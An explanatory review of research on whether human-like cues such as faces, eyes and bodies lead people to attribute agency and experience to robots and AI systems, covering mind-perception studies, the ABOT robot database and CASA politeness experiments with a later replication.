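# Do Human-Like Cues in Robots and AI Agents Make People See Minds in Them?

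## What it means to attribute a mind to a machine

Mind attribution means crediting something with mental capacities, such as the ability to plan or feel pain. People do this constantly with one another, often with animals, and to varying degrees with machines. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study how people do it with machines partly because people may judge whether a machine thinks or feels by its face, body, voice and manner, which may be unrelated to how it works inside.

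Suppose a robot in a clinic shows a human face on its screen in the morning and only a line of text in the afternoon, while its AI model, sensors and task stay the same. If the morning's patients rate the robot as more capable of feeling than the afternoon's patients do, what can we conclude?

In *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013), thirty university students and staff each met a wheeled robot that talked them through taking their own blood pressure. They met it three times, in random order, with its screen showing an animated human face, a silver version of that face with blank holes for eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot". After each meeting they rated from 1 to 7 how far the robot could feel pleasure, feel pain and be conscious, and how far it could think, recognise emotions and communicate. Both sets of ratings were higher with the human face than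 with no face. Ratings for the silver face fell in between, but the difference between the two faces was too small to establish with thirty people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a face increases how much mind people see in a robot than that a more human face increases it further.

The face in this experiment is a human-likeness cue, a feature that makes a machine resemble a person. Eyes, a name, a voice or a conversational manner would count too. Anthropomorphism is the perceiver's act of ascribing human characteristics to something that is not human. It is broader than mind attribution, since someone can call a robot "he" or find it good-looking without crediting it with any mental capacity. Mind attribution can appear in people's ratings, speech or behaviour, and these may not agree.

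### Agency and experience

People judge different mental capacities quite differently, so a single question about how much mind a thing has would obscure those differences. The usual way of separating the capacities comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 completed online surveys. Each survey dealt with one capacity, such as pain or planning, or with one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared 13 characters two at a time and marked on a five-point scale which had more of the capacity. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, humans from fetus to adult, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

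The researchers then calculated how the ratings of 18 capacities correlated across the characters and applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings. They found two dimensions. The first, which they named experience, accounted for 88% of the variance and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven more capacities. The second, agency, accounted for 8% and included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Each character therefore has a score on both dimensions. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

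Kismet was also rated higher in agency than in experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that the robot's agency fell between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, while its experience was about that of a dead person. According to Broadbent and colleagues, Kismet was closest to the dead woman when both dimensions were considered together.

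Two details of the method limit what we can conclude from this. Respondents judged Kismet from a photograph and a short text, without meeting the robot. The text, which Gray, Gray and Wegner reprint in their *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), described Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up people's social signals and answers with "his own", through gaze, facial expression and babbling. The many human-like cues in this description may account for some of the agency people attributed to Kismet. The comparisons were also relative, so we can't tell whether people who thought a dog more capable of pain than Kismet believed Kismet could feel any pain at all.

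In the same supporting material, consciousness loaded almost equally on experience (0.71) and agency (0.69), where a loading is roughly a correlation with the dimension. Someone who calls a chatbot conscious may therefore mean that it feels, that it thinks, or some of both.

The distinction between agency and experience matters because the two go with different moral reactions. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). The reverse was true when they asked which character it would be more painful to harm (0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency). A face that makes a robot seem able to suffer should therefore prompt different moral reactions from a face that makes it seem able to plan, and a total "mind" score would hide that difference.

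Besides the two-dimensional model, Ladak and colleagues mention models with one, three and five dimensions. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that one three-dimensional model splits agency into cognitive capacities, such as self-control, and capacities for planning. There is some reason to keep an open mind about the number of dimensions, since Gray and colleagues derived their two from only 13 characters, and the contrasts that separate God from a frog may not separate one machine from another. But Ladak and colleagues note that other researchers have since found the same two-dimensional structure with robots. Agency and experience also remain the most convenient terms for comparing experiments.

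More recent ratings put machines low on both. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the United States to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. On average, people rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated a robot dog called Jennie highest for experience among the AI systems, but still far below an ant. Such averages can hide minority views. In a nationally representative US survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient.

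### Inflation and over-attribution

Inflation is a rise in attributed mind that a cue causes while the system's inner workings stay the same. To put it a little more exactly, let M(s, p) be the average rating of some capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, that people give to system s under presentation p. The inflation due to a face is then

M(s, face) − M(s, no face).

A negative result would mean that the face lowered the rating. The definition requires the system to be the same in both terms apart from the face, so a robot that gains a face and better conversation in the same upgrade cannot be used to measure the face's effect. The question must also be the same, and the two groups of raters must be comparable. Experimenters make them comparable by assigning people at random or, as Broadbent and colleagues did, by showing everyone every version in shuffled order.

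Inflation shows that somebody has made a mistake. Suppose Ana sees the robot with its face on and rates its capacity for pain at 4 out of 7, while Ben sees it without the face and rates it at 2. The robot's actual capacity for pain, which may be none, is the same both times, because only a picture on a screen changed. At least one of the ratings is therefore wrong, and quite possibly both are. This holds even if nobody knows whether the robot is conscious. The same reasoning applies to averages. If every rating were correct, both averages would equal the true value and the inflation would be zero.

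This argument holds wherever people's beliefs differ, but ratings may not measure those beliefs accurately. Ana and Ben might mean different things by "4". People who see several robots in a row may stretch the scale to mark the contrast between them, so that their ratings differ more than their beliefs do. This makes any particular experiment harder to interpret and is a reason to want evidence besides ratings.

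Ana might also reply that her guess was reasonable. Perhaps she supposes that manufacturers put faces on their more advanced robots, so a face is weak evidence of a mind. That could make her judgement reasonable, given what she knew, without making it accurate. She can't use this defence once she learns that the same robot is behind both screens.

A deeper objection is that there is no fact for Ana and Ben to disagree about. Gray and colleagues begin their paper with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that the eye of the beholder defines every mind. On a strong reading, the robot has more of a mind for Ana than for Ben, and there is nothing further to be right or wrong about. This view seems hard to accept, because it implies that the robot would gain and lose some capacity for pain whenever a technician switched the display. People who wonder whether a machine can suffer do not usually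 mean anything like that. The argument therefore depends on an assumption, shared by most people who ask the question, that the capacity to feel belongs to the system and does not depend on who is looking.

Over-attribution means crediting a system with more mind than the evidence about that system warrants. Finding it requires comparing a rating with that evidence, whereas finding inflation requires only comparing two ratings. So even if the face inflated people's ratings, it did not necessarily make them see too much mind.

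In a hypothetical example, people rate a system's capacity to plan at 10 out of 100 when it has no face and at 25 when it has one, an inflation of 15 points. If the evidence about the system warrants a rating of 5, the face turns a slight overestimate into a large one. If the evidence warrants 30, people underrate the system either way, but the same inflation makes their rating more accurate. This improvement is luck, since the face would presumably have raised ratings by a similar amount on a system that could barely plan.

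How hard it is to tell these cases apart depends on the capacity. Researchers can test whether a system plans or remembers, so they can check people's ratings for much of agency, but they have no comparable test for feeling. Some cases are clear anyway. The robot in the blood-pressure experiment followed dialogues that the experimenters had designed, and hardly anyone would think it could feel pain, so any cue that raises its pain ratings makes them less accurate. Current AI models are a less clear case. Pauketat and colleagues write that experts agree that no sentient AI system exists yet, though most think one is possible. If those experts are right, a cue that raises ratings of feeling will usually make people less accurate. But an experiment on faces cannot establish this by itself, because the conclusion depends on the experts' view of the systems.

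### From a cue to trust or moral concern

Worries about human-like machines usually concern more than ratings. The fear is that a face will lead people to rely on a system that does not deserve it, or to spend concern on something that cannot suffer. For that to happen through mind attribution, the evidence has to support a chain with four links:

cue → perceived human-likeness → attributed mind → trust or moral concern

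The first step is a cue that an experimenter can vary without changing the rest of the system. People must then notice the cue as human-like, which they may not do automatically. They did in the blood-pressure experiment, where the robot's average human-likeness on a scale from 0 to 100 was about 22 with no face, 39 with the silver face, and 49 with the human face, still only about halfway up the scale.

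Next, perceived human-likeness has to go along with attributed mind. The same experiment gives more mixed evidence for this link. When the robot had a human face, people who found it more human-like also tended to credit it with more experience (a correlation of 0.59). With the silver face, the correlation was 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of thirty people. A description of the machine or a conversation with it might also lead people to attribute more mind to it without changing how human it looks.

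Finally, attributing a mind to a machine has to affect trust or moral concern. Broadbent and colleagues found that the face did not change how trustworthy the robot seemed. Ratings averaged 2.57 out of 3 with the human face and 2.70 with none. This result should not count for much against the last link, because scores so close to the maximum had almost no room to rise. The measure also covered only impressions of the robot's character, using word pairs such as honest and dishonest, and not whether anyone would act on its advice.

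Pauketat and colleagues tested the last link, from attributed mind to moral concern, more cleanly by varying the attributed mind directly and leaving appearance out. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, they described an AI system as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did. This supports the link but leaves open whether a face would ever lead people to attribute enough mind to a machine to raise their moral concern.

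Two research traditions bear on where the chain might break. One is CASA ("computers are social actors"), the idea that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it. If it is correct, people could treat a machine politely or even trust it while skipping the third link.

The uncanny valley is the proposed drop in liking and rise in eeriness for figures that look almost, but not fully, human. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) suggested that a human-looking robot may unsettle people because it appears to have a human mind. If so, people could feel less goodwill toward a robot when they attribute more mind to it.

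### Why the question is now practical

Until recently the robot with two faces was mostly a laboratory device, but it is now close to an ordinary design decision because developers build AI models for robots separately from the robots' bodies. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Its successor, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November, has already controlled a humanoid on car production lines. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reported that the humanoid, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany and placed them in order for assembly, with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose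 the number of trials. Someone who watches Apollo 2 sort brackets may form a different idea of what the model can do or feel than someone who watches a bench-mounted arm do the same job with the same model.

Systems with no body raise the question on a larger scale. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though the researchers could not say which led to which. These figures describe how young people use AI, and someone can confide in a chatbot regularly without believing that it feels anything.

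## The case that a human look makes people see a mind

People know much more about other people than about machines, and on one influential view, this is why a robot's face matters. When a machine looks like a person, people make sense of it using what they know about people, including that people think and feel. In its strongest form, the view is that a human look alone makes people attribute more of a mind to a machine, even if its behavior is unchanged and they know it is a machine.

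### The three-factor theory

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed in *On seeing human* that three psychological factors determine when people anthropomorphise something. The first is elicited agent knowledge, the knowledge about humans that comes to mind and seems to apply to the thing. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to explain and understand what the thing does. The third is sociality motivation, the desire for social contact.

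Suppose a robot with a face stops suddenly in a hospital corridor. The face reminds a passing patient of people, who usually stop for a reason, so she thinks the robot has noticed something. She is more likely to think this if she needs to know where the robot will go next, and more likely still if she has had no visitors all week. A robot shaped like a filing cabinet would remind her less of people, even if it stopped in the same way.

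*Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) reviews earlier findings that fit this account. People tend to see more mind in things that behave unpredictably. They are also more likely to explain a thing's behaviour by its intentions when they expect to deal with it repeatedly, or when they are lonely and have no human company.

Only elicited agent knowledge depends directly on how the machine looks, because the two motives belong to the person looking. Giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of a human, according to *Are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article on Epley's work. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) read the theory as saying that anthropomorphism is caused partly by the object and partly by the person. They used it to predict that people would anthropomorphise a humanoid robot more than a non-humanoid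 one.

So the theory implies that adding a face or a human-shaped body to an otherwise unchanged machine should make people attribute more of a mind to it, and that a closer resemblance should increase this further. The same face should also have more effect on a lonely or puzzled person than on a contented expert. But the theory does not specify whether the increase is gradual or sudden. People might apply their knowledge of humans a little more with each human feature, or they might not apply it until a machine looks human enough and then apply it all at once. It is also unclear from the theory whether a face should make people think the machine can feel, plan or both.

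### Measuring how human a robot looks

To test whether people see more mind in robots that look more human, researchers need a measure of human likeness that does not include questions about minds. *What is Human-like?* (Phillips, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) provides one in the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), a collection of standardised robot photographs, each with a human-likeness score.

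Paul Marks described in Communications of the ACM how they built it. The team gathered photographs of 200 robots and had 98 people online rate how human-like each one looked. More than 1,000 other people then identified which of 18 physical features each robot had, such as eyes, eyebrows, fingers or wheels. The team used both sets of answers to derive a formula that predicts a robot's human-likeness score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from its features. For instance, a robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises the score to 30.1.

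Jibo, a tabletop assistant, scores 1.4 for human-like appearance. Nao, a doll-sized robot that walks on two legs and is often cited as a typical humanoid, scores only 45.9. Nadine, an android, has the top score of 96.95, according to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025). Most of the gap between Nao and Nadine comes from details such as skin, hair and eyelashes, which a robot can lack even if it has a head, two arms and two legs.

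The database later grew to 251 robots. Malle, who helped create it, reduced the features to 16 in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines* (2019) and found that they fall into three groups: surface features such as skin and hair, body parts such as arms and legs, and facial features such as eyes and a mouth. Together, the three groups predict about 80% of overall human-likeness. *RoSIP* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists a fourth group, for wheels and treads.

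A single score can conceal large differences in how a robot comes by it. Three of the robots in Malle's slides have almost the same overall score but very different features, each group scored here from 0 to 1:

| Robot | Overall score | Surface | Body | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flobi | 46.3 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Nao | 45.9 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Metal Rebel | 45.1 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

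If faces and bodies lead people to attribute different capacities, these robots should seem to have different minds even though they are equally human-like overall. Malle argues for something like this, but he also found that the overall human-likeness score mattered. When 510 people each rated one of 24 robots, those that looked more human got higher ratings for emotion (a correlation of 0.60), for social and moral thinking (0.52) and for perceiving and acting on the world (0.49). Squaring these correlations suggests that human-likeness accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of the differences in ratings among the robots. That is a large share, given that a robot's looks need not have anything to do with how it works.

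Such correlations cannot show that the human look was responsible, since the 24 robots differed in many other ways. *What is the ROBO-GAP dataset?* (Perugia, Guidi and colleagues, 2022) reports ratings of how old and how masculine or feminine the ABOT robots seem, and either impression could affect how much mind people see. The photographs are another problem. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist whom Marks interviewed, objected that the cut-out pictures on white backgrounds show neither a robot's motion nor its size, and that meeting a robot leaves a different impression. To avoid both problems, an experimenter has to change the face on one robot and let people meet it.

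### One robot with three displays

Broadbent and colleagues did this with the blood-pressure robot. They kept the body, voice and task constant, and the human face raised ratings of both agency and experience. The change of display accounts for about 24% of the variation in each person's agency ratings across the three meetings and about 28% for experience, as calculated from the F statistics in their paper. These effects are large for a change of picture on a screen. With every display, people who found the robot more human-like also rated its agency higher, but the correlation was much stronger with the human face (0.68) than with the silver face (0.36) or no face (0.37).

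The silver face also raised both ratings above those for no face, even though it had blank holes for eyes. The evidence is weaker here, especially for agency, where the p-value of 0.049 was just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. But it suggests that a face can have an effect without looking very human. One participant thought the faceless robot was in some ways more honest, because without a face they knew there was no person inside.

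It is less clear that the face worked by looking human, because adding either face also added lip movement in time with the speech. Expressive behaviour may matter separately. In *EmoACT* (2025), a robot that displayed emotions often got higher experience ratings than a basic version, yet people rated the two about equally on a standard anthropomorphism questionnaire. The comparison between the two faces is therefore the fairest test of human-likeness in Broadbent's experiment, since the researchers made both from the same 3D shape and animated them with the same software. The result was inconclusive (p = 0.259 for agency and 0.072 for experience). Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the silver face lacked eyes as well as skin.

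With only thirty people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the faces, so the result is only weak evidence against the view. But any tendency to exaggerate the contrast between robots was probably strong here, because the researchers told participants they wanted to know which robot people preferred, and the display was almost the only thing to compare.

In *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people in a brain scanner played games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer algorithm. They too attributed more mind to the more human-like opponents, although how social an opponent seemed mattered more. This is a less controlled test of looks than Broadbent's, because the four opponents differed in much more than the face.

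### Robots with and without eyes

The silver face had no eyes, so it could not show what eyes contribute. Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster investigated this directly in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026). They used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of full-bodied humanoid robots, with each robot appearing both with eyes and with its eyes digitally removed. Dolan (2026) describes both of their experiments in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*.

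In the first, 200 adults each saw 24 of the pictures and answered four questions about each robot on a scale from 1 to 9, such as whether it could feel fear or act with self-control. They rated robots with eyes higher on both agency and experience. The increase was larger for robots with childlike proportions than for adult-looking ones. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025) reports the increase both for eyes on a screen and for eyes set into a moulded face. Neither account gives the size of the increase.

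Robots with screens for faces got slightly higher ratings than robots with humanoid faces, even though a screen is less human, which suggests that resemblance to humans isn't the only factor. The researchers suspect that people associate screens with advanced technology. If so, people also attribute mind based on how sophisticated a machine seems, and a human-like feature could raise ratings partly by making a robot look more advanced.

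The second experiment used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words that share a response key. Of 100 new participants, 51 sorted robots with words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and 49 sorted them with words about experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". They were quicker when robots with eyes shared a key with the words for having more mind. This makes it less likely that the first result came only from people guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. Hietanen takes this as evidence that eyes affect mind perception before conscious thought. That may be right, but people could also be quick to pair eyes with "sensitive" because human eyes express emotion, whatever they believe about the robot.

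People may also react differently to a face with its eyes removed than to one designed without eyes. A robot with blank skin where its eyes should be might look damaged, and people could rate it lower for that reason. The pictures were still, and all the participants came from Western, English-speaking countries.

Eyes may matter for reasons other than making the whole figure look more human. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* reports that gaze had similar effects on whether people thought an agent was trying to communicate when the agent looked human and when it looked robotic, as long as its eyes were built like human ones. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, displayed eyes on top of a moving cube-shaped robot and asked people how much it seemed like a live animal or seemed to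 have intentions. Ratings were higher when the eyes were on the side it was moving towards. People seem to have used the eyes to make sense of where the cube was going, even though it did not look human. This is compatible with the three-factor theory but not with a simple scale of human-likeness.

### A steady rise or a threshold

None of this shows how people's attribution of mind changes as a robot goes from plainly mechanical to nearly human. Martini and colleagues tried to measure that change across the whole range. They started with pictures of three heads: a mechanical robot called EDDIE, a smoother humanoid robot and a real person. They then used morphing software to blend the first into the second and the second into the third. In their first experiment, the blends changed in steps of 10%, and 160 online workers rated every picture from 1 to 7 on five questions, including whether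 the figure looked as if it had a mind and whether it would feel pain if it fell.

Ratings hardly changed between the two robots and then climbed steeply towards the human. The researchers described this with two straight lines:

rating = a + bX for pictures before the breakpoint d

rating = e + cX for pictures after it

X is a picture's position in the series, and b and c are the slopes. On the question about having a mind, the rating rose 0.03 points per step before the breakpoint and 0.44 after it. On average, the breakpoint came about a quarter of the way from the humanoid robot to the person.

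A second experiment showed 158 new workers 11 of the pictures and asked them 39 questions in eight categories, such as emotions and cognitive skills. The same bend appeared, this time about halfway from the humanoid robot to the person. Before the bend, the slope was reliably above zero in seven of the eight categories, but ratings rose by less than half a point from the mechanical robot to the humanoid one.

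Martini and colleagues compared how well two straight lines joined at a bend and a smooth quadratic curve fit the data. They used the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better. In the first experiment the two lines scored 73.77 and the curve scored 74.14. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 is too small to favour either model. In the second experiment the two lines fit much better, scoring 74.33 against the curve's 142.01. But the researchers did not try an S-shaped curve, which can also stay low and then climb quickly without a sharp break.

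They also concluded from the bend that people first decide whether a thing could have a mind, and that its looks affect how much of each capacity they attribute to it only after it passes that test. Part of their argument is that the breakpoint was the same for every capacity. That was true in the second experiment, but in the first, the breakpoint for feeling pain was almost three steps closer to the human end than the breakpoint for looking alive. The 95% confidence intervals for the two do not overlap, although the paper treats them as overlapping. If people need a thing to look more human before they attribute pain to it than before they see it as alive, a single decision about whether it could have a mind cannot explain both breakpoints.

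The rating scale could have produced some of the bend. People's inclination to see a mind may rise steadily from picture to picture, but begin so low that they would rate the first few pictures below 1 if they could. Since 1 is the lowest possible answer, their ratings would stay flat at first and then climb. The ratings for pain fit this explanation well, since they started lowest, at about 1.6, and had the latest breakpoint. Ratings of whether the robot would be an interesting conversationalist fit it badly. They started at 2.4, which left more room for small differences to show, but still rose by only 0.01 per step. The scale's lower limit therefore probably exaggerated the flat stretch but didn't create all of it.

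Low average ratings can hide minority views, and some people may also hold back what they believe. Giebeler's *In the Face of Uncertainty* suggests that some people are reluctant to say a robot feels because saying so seems to break a social norm. If a human face made people more willing to say it, ratings could rise without any change in what they believe.

A more basic problem is that the series ended with a photograph of a real person. Where ratings climbed, the pictures contained more and more of an actual human face, so it is unsurprising that participants attributed a mind to what they saw. Martini and colleagues acknowledge that the bend may come from their use of three separate images rather than from a real division between things with and without minds.

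Wiese, one of the three researchers, later co-authored a study of real robot designs that found a different curve. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator* (Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese, 2026), 300 people rated photographs of all 251 ABOT robots. Each robot received 30 ratings for agency and 30 for experience. According to the summary on their TU Berlin website, both ratings rose with human-likeness, but experience levelled off at medium human-likeness and agency dipped among the most human-like robots.

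This seems almost the opposite of a threshold, because the gains in perceived experience come early and then stop. But the two results may be compatible, since they cover different ranges. ABOT includes machines with no face or limbs, and its early gains could come from adding them. Both of Martini's robots already had faces, and the main change between them was a shell that covered the wiring and made the head oval. ABOT also stops at androids, whereas Martini's series continues to a person. So a first face may add a good deal, refining a robotic face may add little, and looking like an actual human may add a great deal more. This is a conjecture, since neither series covers the whole range, but it fits the silver face and the eyes experiments better than a steady rise or a single threshold does.

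### Humanoids that stay visibly mechanical

The shape of the curve relating human-likeness to attributed mind matters most for robots like Nao, which have a head, arms and legs but would not be mistaken for people. If attributed mind rose steadily with human-likeness, such robots would produce roughly half the effect of a perfect android. Each added human feature, such as eyebrows, would strengthen the effect slightly, so designers could adjust it as they chose.

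If there is a threshold near the human end, looks would add almost nothing to the mind people see in these robots. Keeping the metal visible would be enough to prevent inflated ratings, and only androids with skin and hair would be a concern. A plateau would be the least comfortable result, because people would already attribute nearly as much experience to a visibly mechanical humanoid as to an android. Making a robot less lifelike than an android would then do little to lower its ratings, and a designer who wanted lower ones would have to remove the face or the limbs.

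The threshold seems the hardest of these to defend for actual robots. The silver face in Broadbent's experiment looked far from human but still led people to attribute more mind to the robot. Hietanen and colleagues also found that eyes had an effect on figures that were recognisably robots. Visible machinery therefore does not seem to prevent human-like cues from raising ratings of mind, although it may keep those ratings low. It is uncertain how well this applies to the newest humanoids, because the 251 robots in ABOT all date from before 2018. Hu and colleagues have added 49 more, mostly from 2023 or later, but their scale measures how well a robot seems able to perceive and respond to people, not whether it seems to have a mind.

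People's first impressions of a robot may also change. Broadbent and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected too much of a robot lowered their expectations after interacting with it. Someone who works beside a humanoid for a month may therefore see less mind in it than someone who rates its photograph in a few seconds.

Leaving off a robot's face may not stop people from seeing a mind in it. Giebeler and colleagues found that body parts, particularly in combination with facial features, best explained how much agency people saw in a robot, while how much experience they saw depended on the body, face and surface together. Martini's pictures showed only heads, so they could not have revealed the body's effect. People might think a factory humanoid with a blank panel for a face cannot feel anything, but still think it can make decisions because it has arms and hands.

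## The case that people treat machines socially without believing they have minds

People may be polite even to a machine with no face, limbs or voice. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues found that experienced computer users rated a plain desktop computer more favourably when the computer itself asked for the ratings. The users insisted afterwards that they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer.

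If people who said they didn't think a machine had a mind were right about their own beliefs, then politeness towards a machine is poor evidence that anyone sees a mind in it. If CASA ("computers are social actors") is correct, human-like cues such as a face, or even a few lines of text, could lead people to treat a machine like a person whether or not they think it has a mind.

### Social responses without belief

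Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. They supported this with 35 studies. Their method was to take a finding about how people treat one another, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again. For example, because people like those who praise them, Reeves and Nass predicted that people would like a computer that praises them.

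In their view, such responses are automatic. People can remind themselves that a computer is only a tool, but this takes effort, and they tend to stop when they are tired or busy. Very simple cues can also prompt these responses. Text on a black-and-white screen was enough in the politeness experiments, and adding a human voice made no difference. Even people who write their own programs respond this way.

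Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people could safely treat it as one without checking, and human brains have not had time to adapt to computers. Habit would explain the experimental results just as well. In a 2000 review of the experiments, Nass and Moon described politeness and reciprocity towards computers as "overlearned" behaviour, meaning roughly that people have practised it so much that they no longer think about it. If the behaviour is a habit, people could unlearn it within a few years, whereas an evolved response should last for many generations.

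Nass (1992) at first called the effect anthropomorphism, writing in *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of a Stanford seminar talk, that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism". By 1996 he and Reeves used the word only for the mistaken belief that an inanimate object is human, which they thought was rare and could not explain their results. Nass and Moon also rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation, defining it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that an object has human characteristics (quoted in Lombard and Xu, 2021, *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*).

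Part of this disagreement is about words. Other researchers use "anthropomorphism" more broadly, and Lombard and Xu cite work suggesting that people can anthropomorphise without thinking. But the distinction between behaviour and belief matters under either definition. Suppose Ana thanks the clinic's blood-pressure robot as she leaves. She might think it appreciates her thanks, or she might thank anything that has just helped her. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so we cannot infer from it whether she attributes a mind to the robot. CASA experiments measure behaviour of this kind, or ratings of how helpful and friendly a computer was. Even if every one had succeeded, they would not show that people believe computers can feel or think.

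Politeness toward a computer would not show that people see no mind in it, either. Reeves and Nass chose participants who were unlikely to believe that computers have feelings, but this is weaker evidence of disbelief than asking each of them. They also wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which seems to allow for a fleeting, unconscious belief that the computer is a person, one the participant would reject on reflection. On that reading, people do briefly attribute something like a mind to the computer. If the response is just a habit, they need not attribute anything to it. Politeness alone cannot show which explanation is right, and it is hard to think of a questionnaire that could.

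### The politeness experiment

If a teacher asks you how good her lesson was, you will probably give a kinder answer than if a stranger asks. Answers to the teacher should also vary less, because nearly everyone will say something nice. In their experiment, Reeves and Nass predicted the same two patterns when people answered a computer's questions about its own performance.

They invited 22 people to work with a computer, one at a time. It displayed only text and buttons. The session had four stages:

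1. **Tutoring.** The computer presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each one, participants indicated how much they already knew about it. The experimenters said the computer would use these answers to choose further facts, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
2. **Test.** The computer then tested them on what they had learned.
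3. **Self-praise.** It told them which answers were right and announced that it had done a great job itself.
4. **Evaluation.** Half the participants rated the session on that same computer. The other half answered identical questions on another computer across the room. The questions asked how well 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", described the session.

The computer's self-praise makes the polite answer obvious, much as a teacher would by saying "I thought that went very well" before asking for your opinion. In the version that Heyselaar (2023) later repeated in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, the computer told everyone that they had answered the same 8 of 12 questions correctly, although the questions had no correct answers.

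In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) found that people who rated a computer on that same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives than people who answered on a second computer, and their ratings varied less. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, which makes it less likely that the second computer's position explained the difference. The effect appeared in 30 people who used text-based computers and again in 30 who used computers with voices.

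None of the participants guessed that the study was about politeness, so they were probably not trying to help the experimenters. They also had as much to gain from honesty on one computer as on the other. The design therefore isolates the effect of which computer asks the question well. Its main weakness is its very small groups, of about ten people each, so a few unusually generous participants could have changed the result considerably.

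### The programmer objection

People might be polite to a computer because they are thinking of its programmer, which would be much less surprising, since programmers have feelings. Reeves and Nass asked participants about this, and none said they had considered the programmer while answering. Their better argument doesn't depend on people knowing their own motives. Participants who used two computers were less kind on the second, even though they assumed the same person had programmed both. If they had wanted to spare that person's feelings, they should have been equally kind on both.

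This reply works less well if people think of a programmer as attached to a particular machine, or of a program as reporting back to someone. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, therefore tested the objection. In their first experiment, every participant had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people always have the programmer in mind already, the second description should change nothing, but the groups responded differently. A second experiment replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room, and the description again made a difference.

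This is good evidence that people do not normally treat a computer as a mere channel to its programmer. They may still think vaguely of the programmer, and an explicit instruction could have made that thought more vivid. The result is also a problem for the strongest version of CASA. If people responded to computers exactly as they respond to people, it should not have mattered which they thought they were dealing with. The result better fits the weaker claim that people treat the computer as a social partner in its own right, but not exactly as they would treat a person.

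### A replication thirty years later

Evelien Heyselaar repeated the text-based experiment in 2022 with 132 people, mostly students in their early twenties, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts closely but used a modern Dell computer. She left out the paper questionnaire and compared only the two computer conditions. In one, 74 people answered on the same computer, and in the other, 58 answered on an identical one in the next room.

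The original comparison had 10 people in each condition. The table gives the average positivity score and the spread of the answers, measured as the standard deviation averaged across the questions.

| Experiment | Score, same computer | Score, other computer | Spread, same computer | Spread, other computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 people | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Heyselaar, 132 people | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

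The original difference was very large for a social psychology experiment, at about 1.6 standard deviations, calculated from the reported t statistic. The replication found neither that difference (p = 0.852) nor the difference in spread. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from Heyselaar's figures, runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.31 standard deviations. An effect near the original size is therefore very unlikely in these students, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

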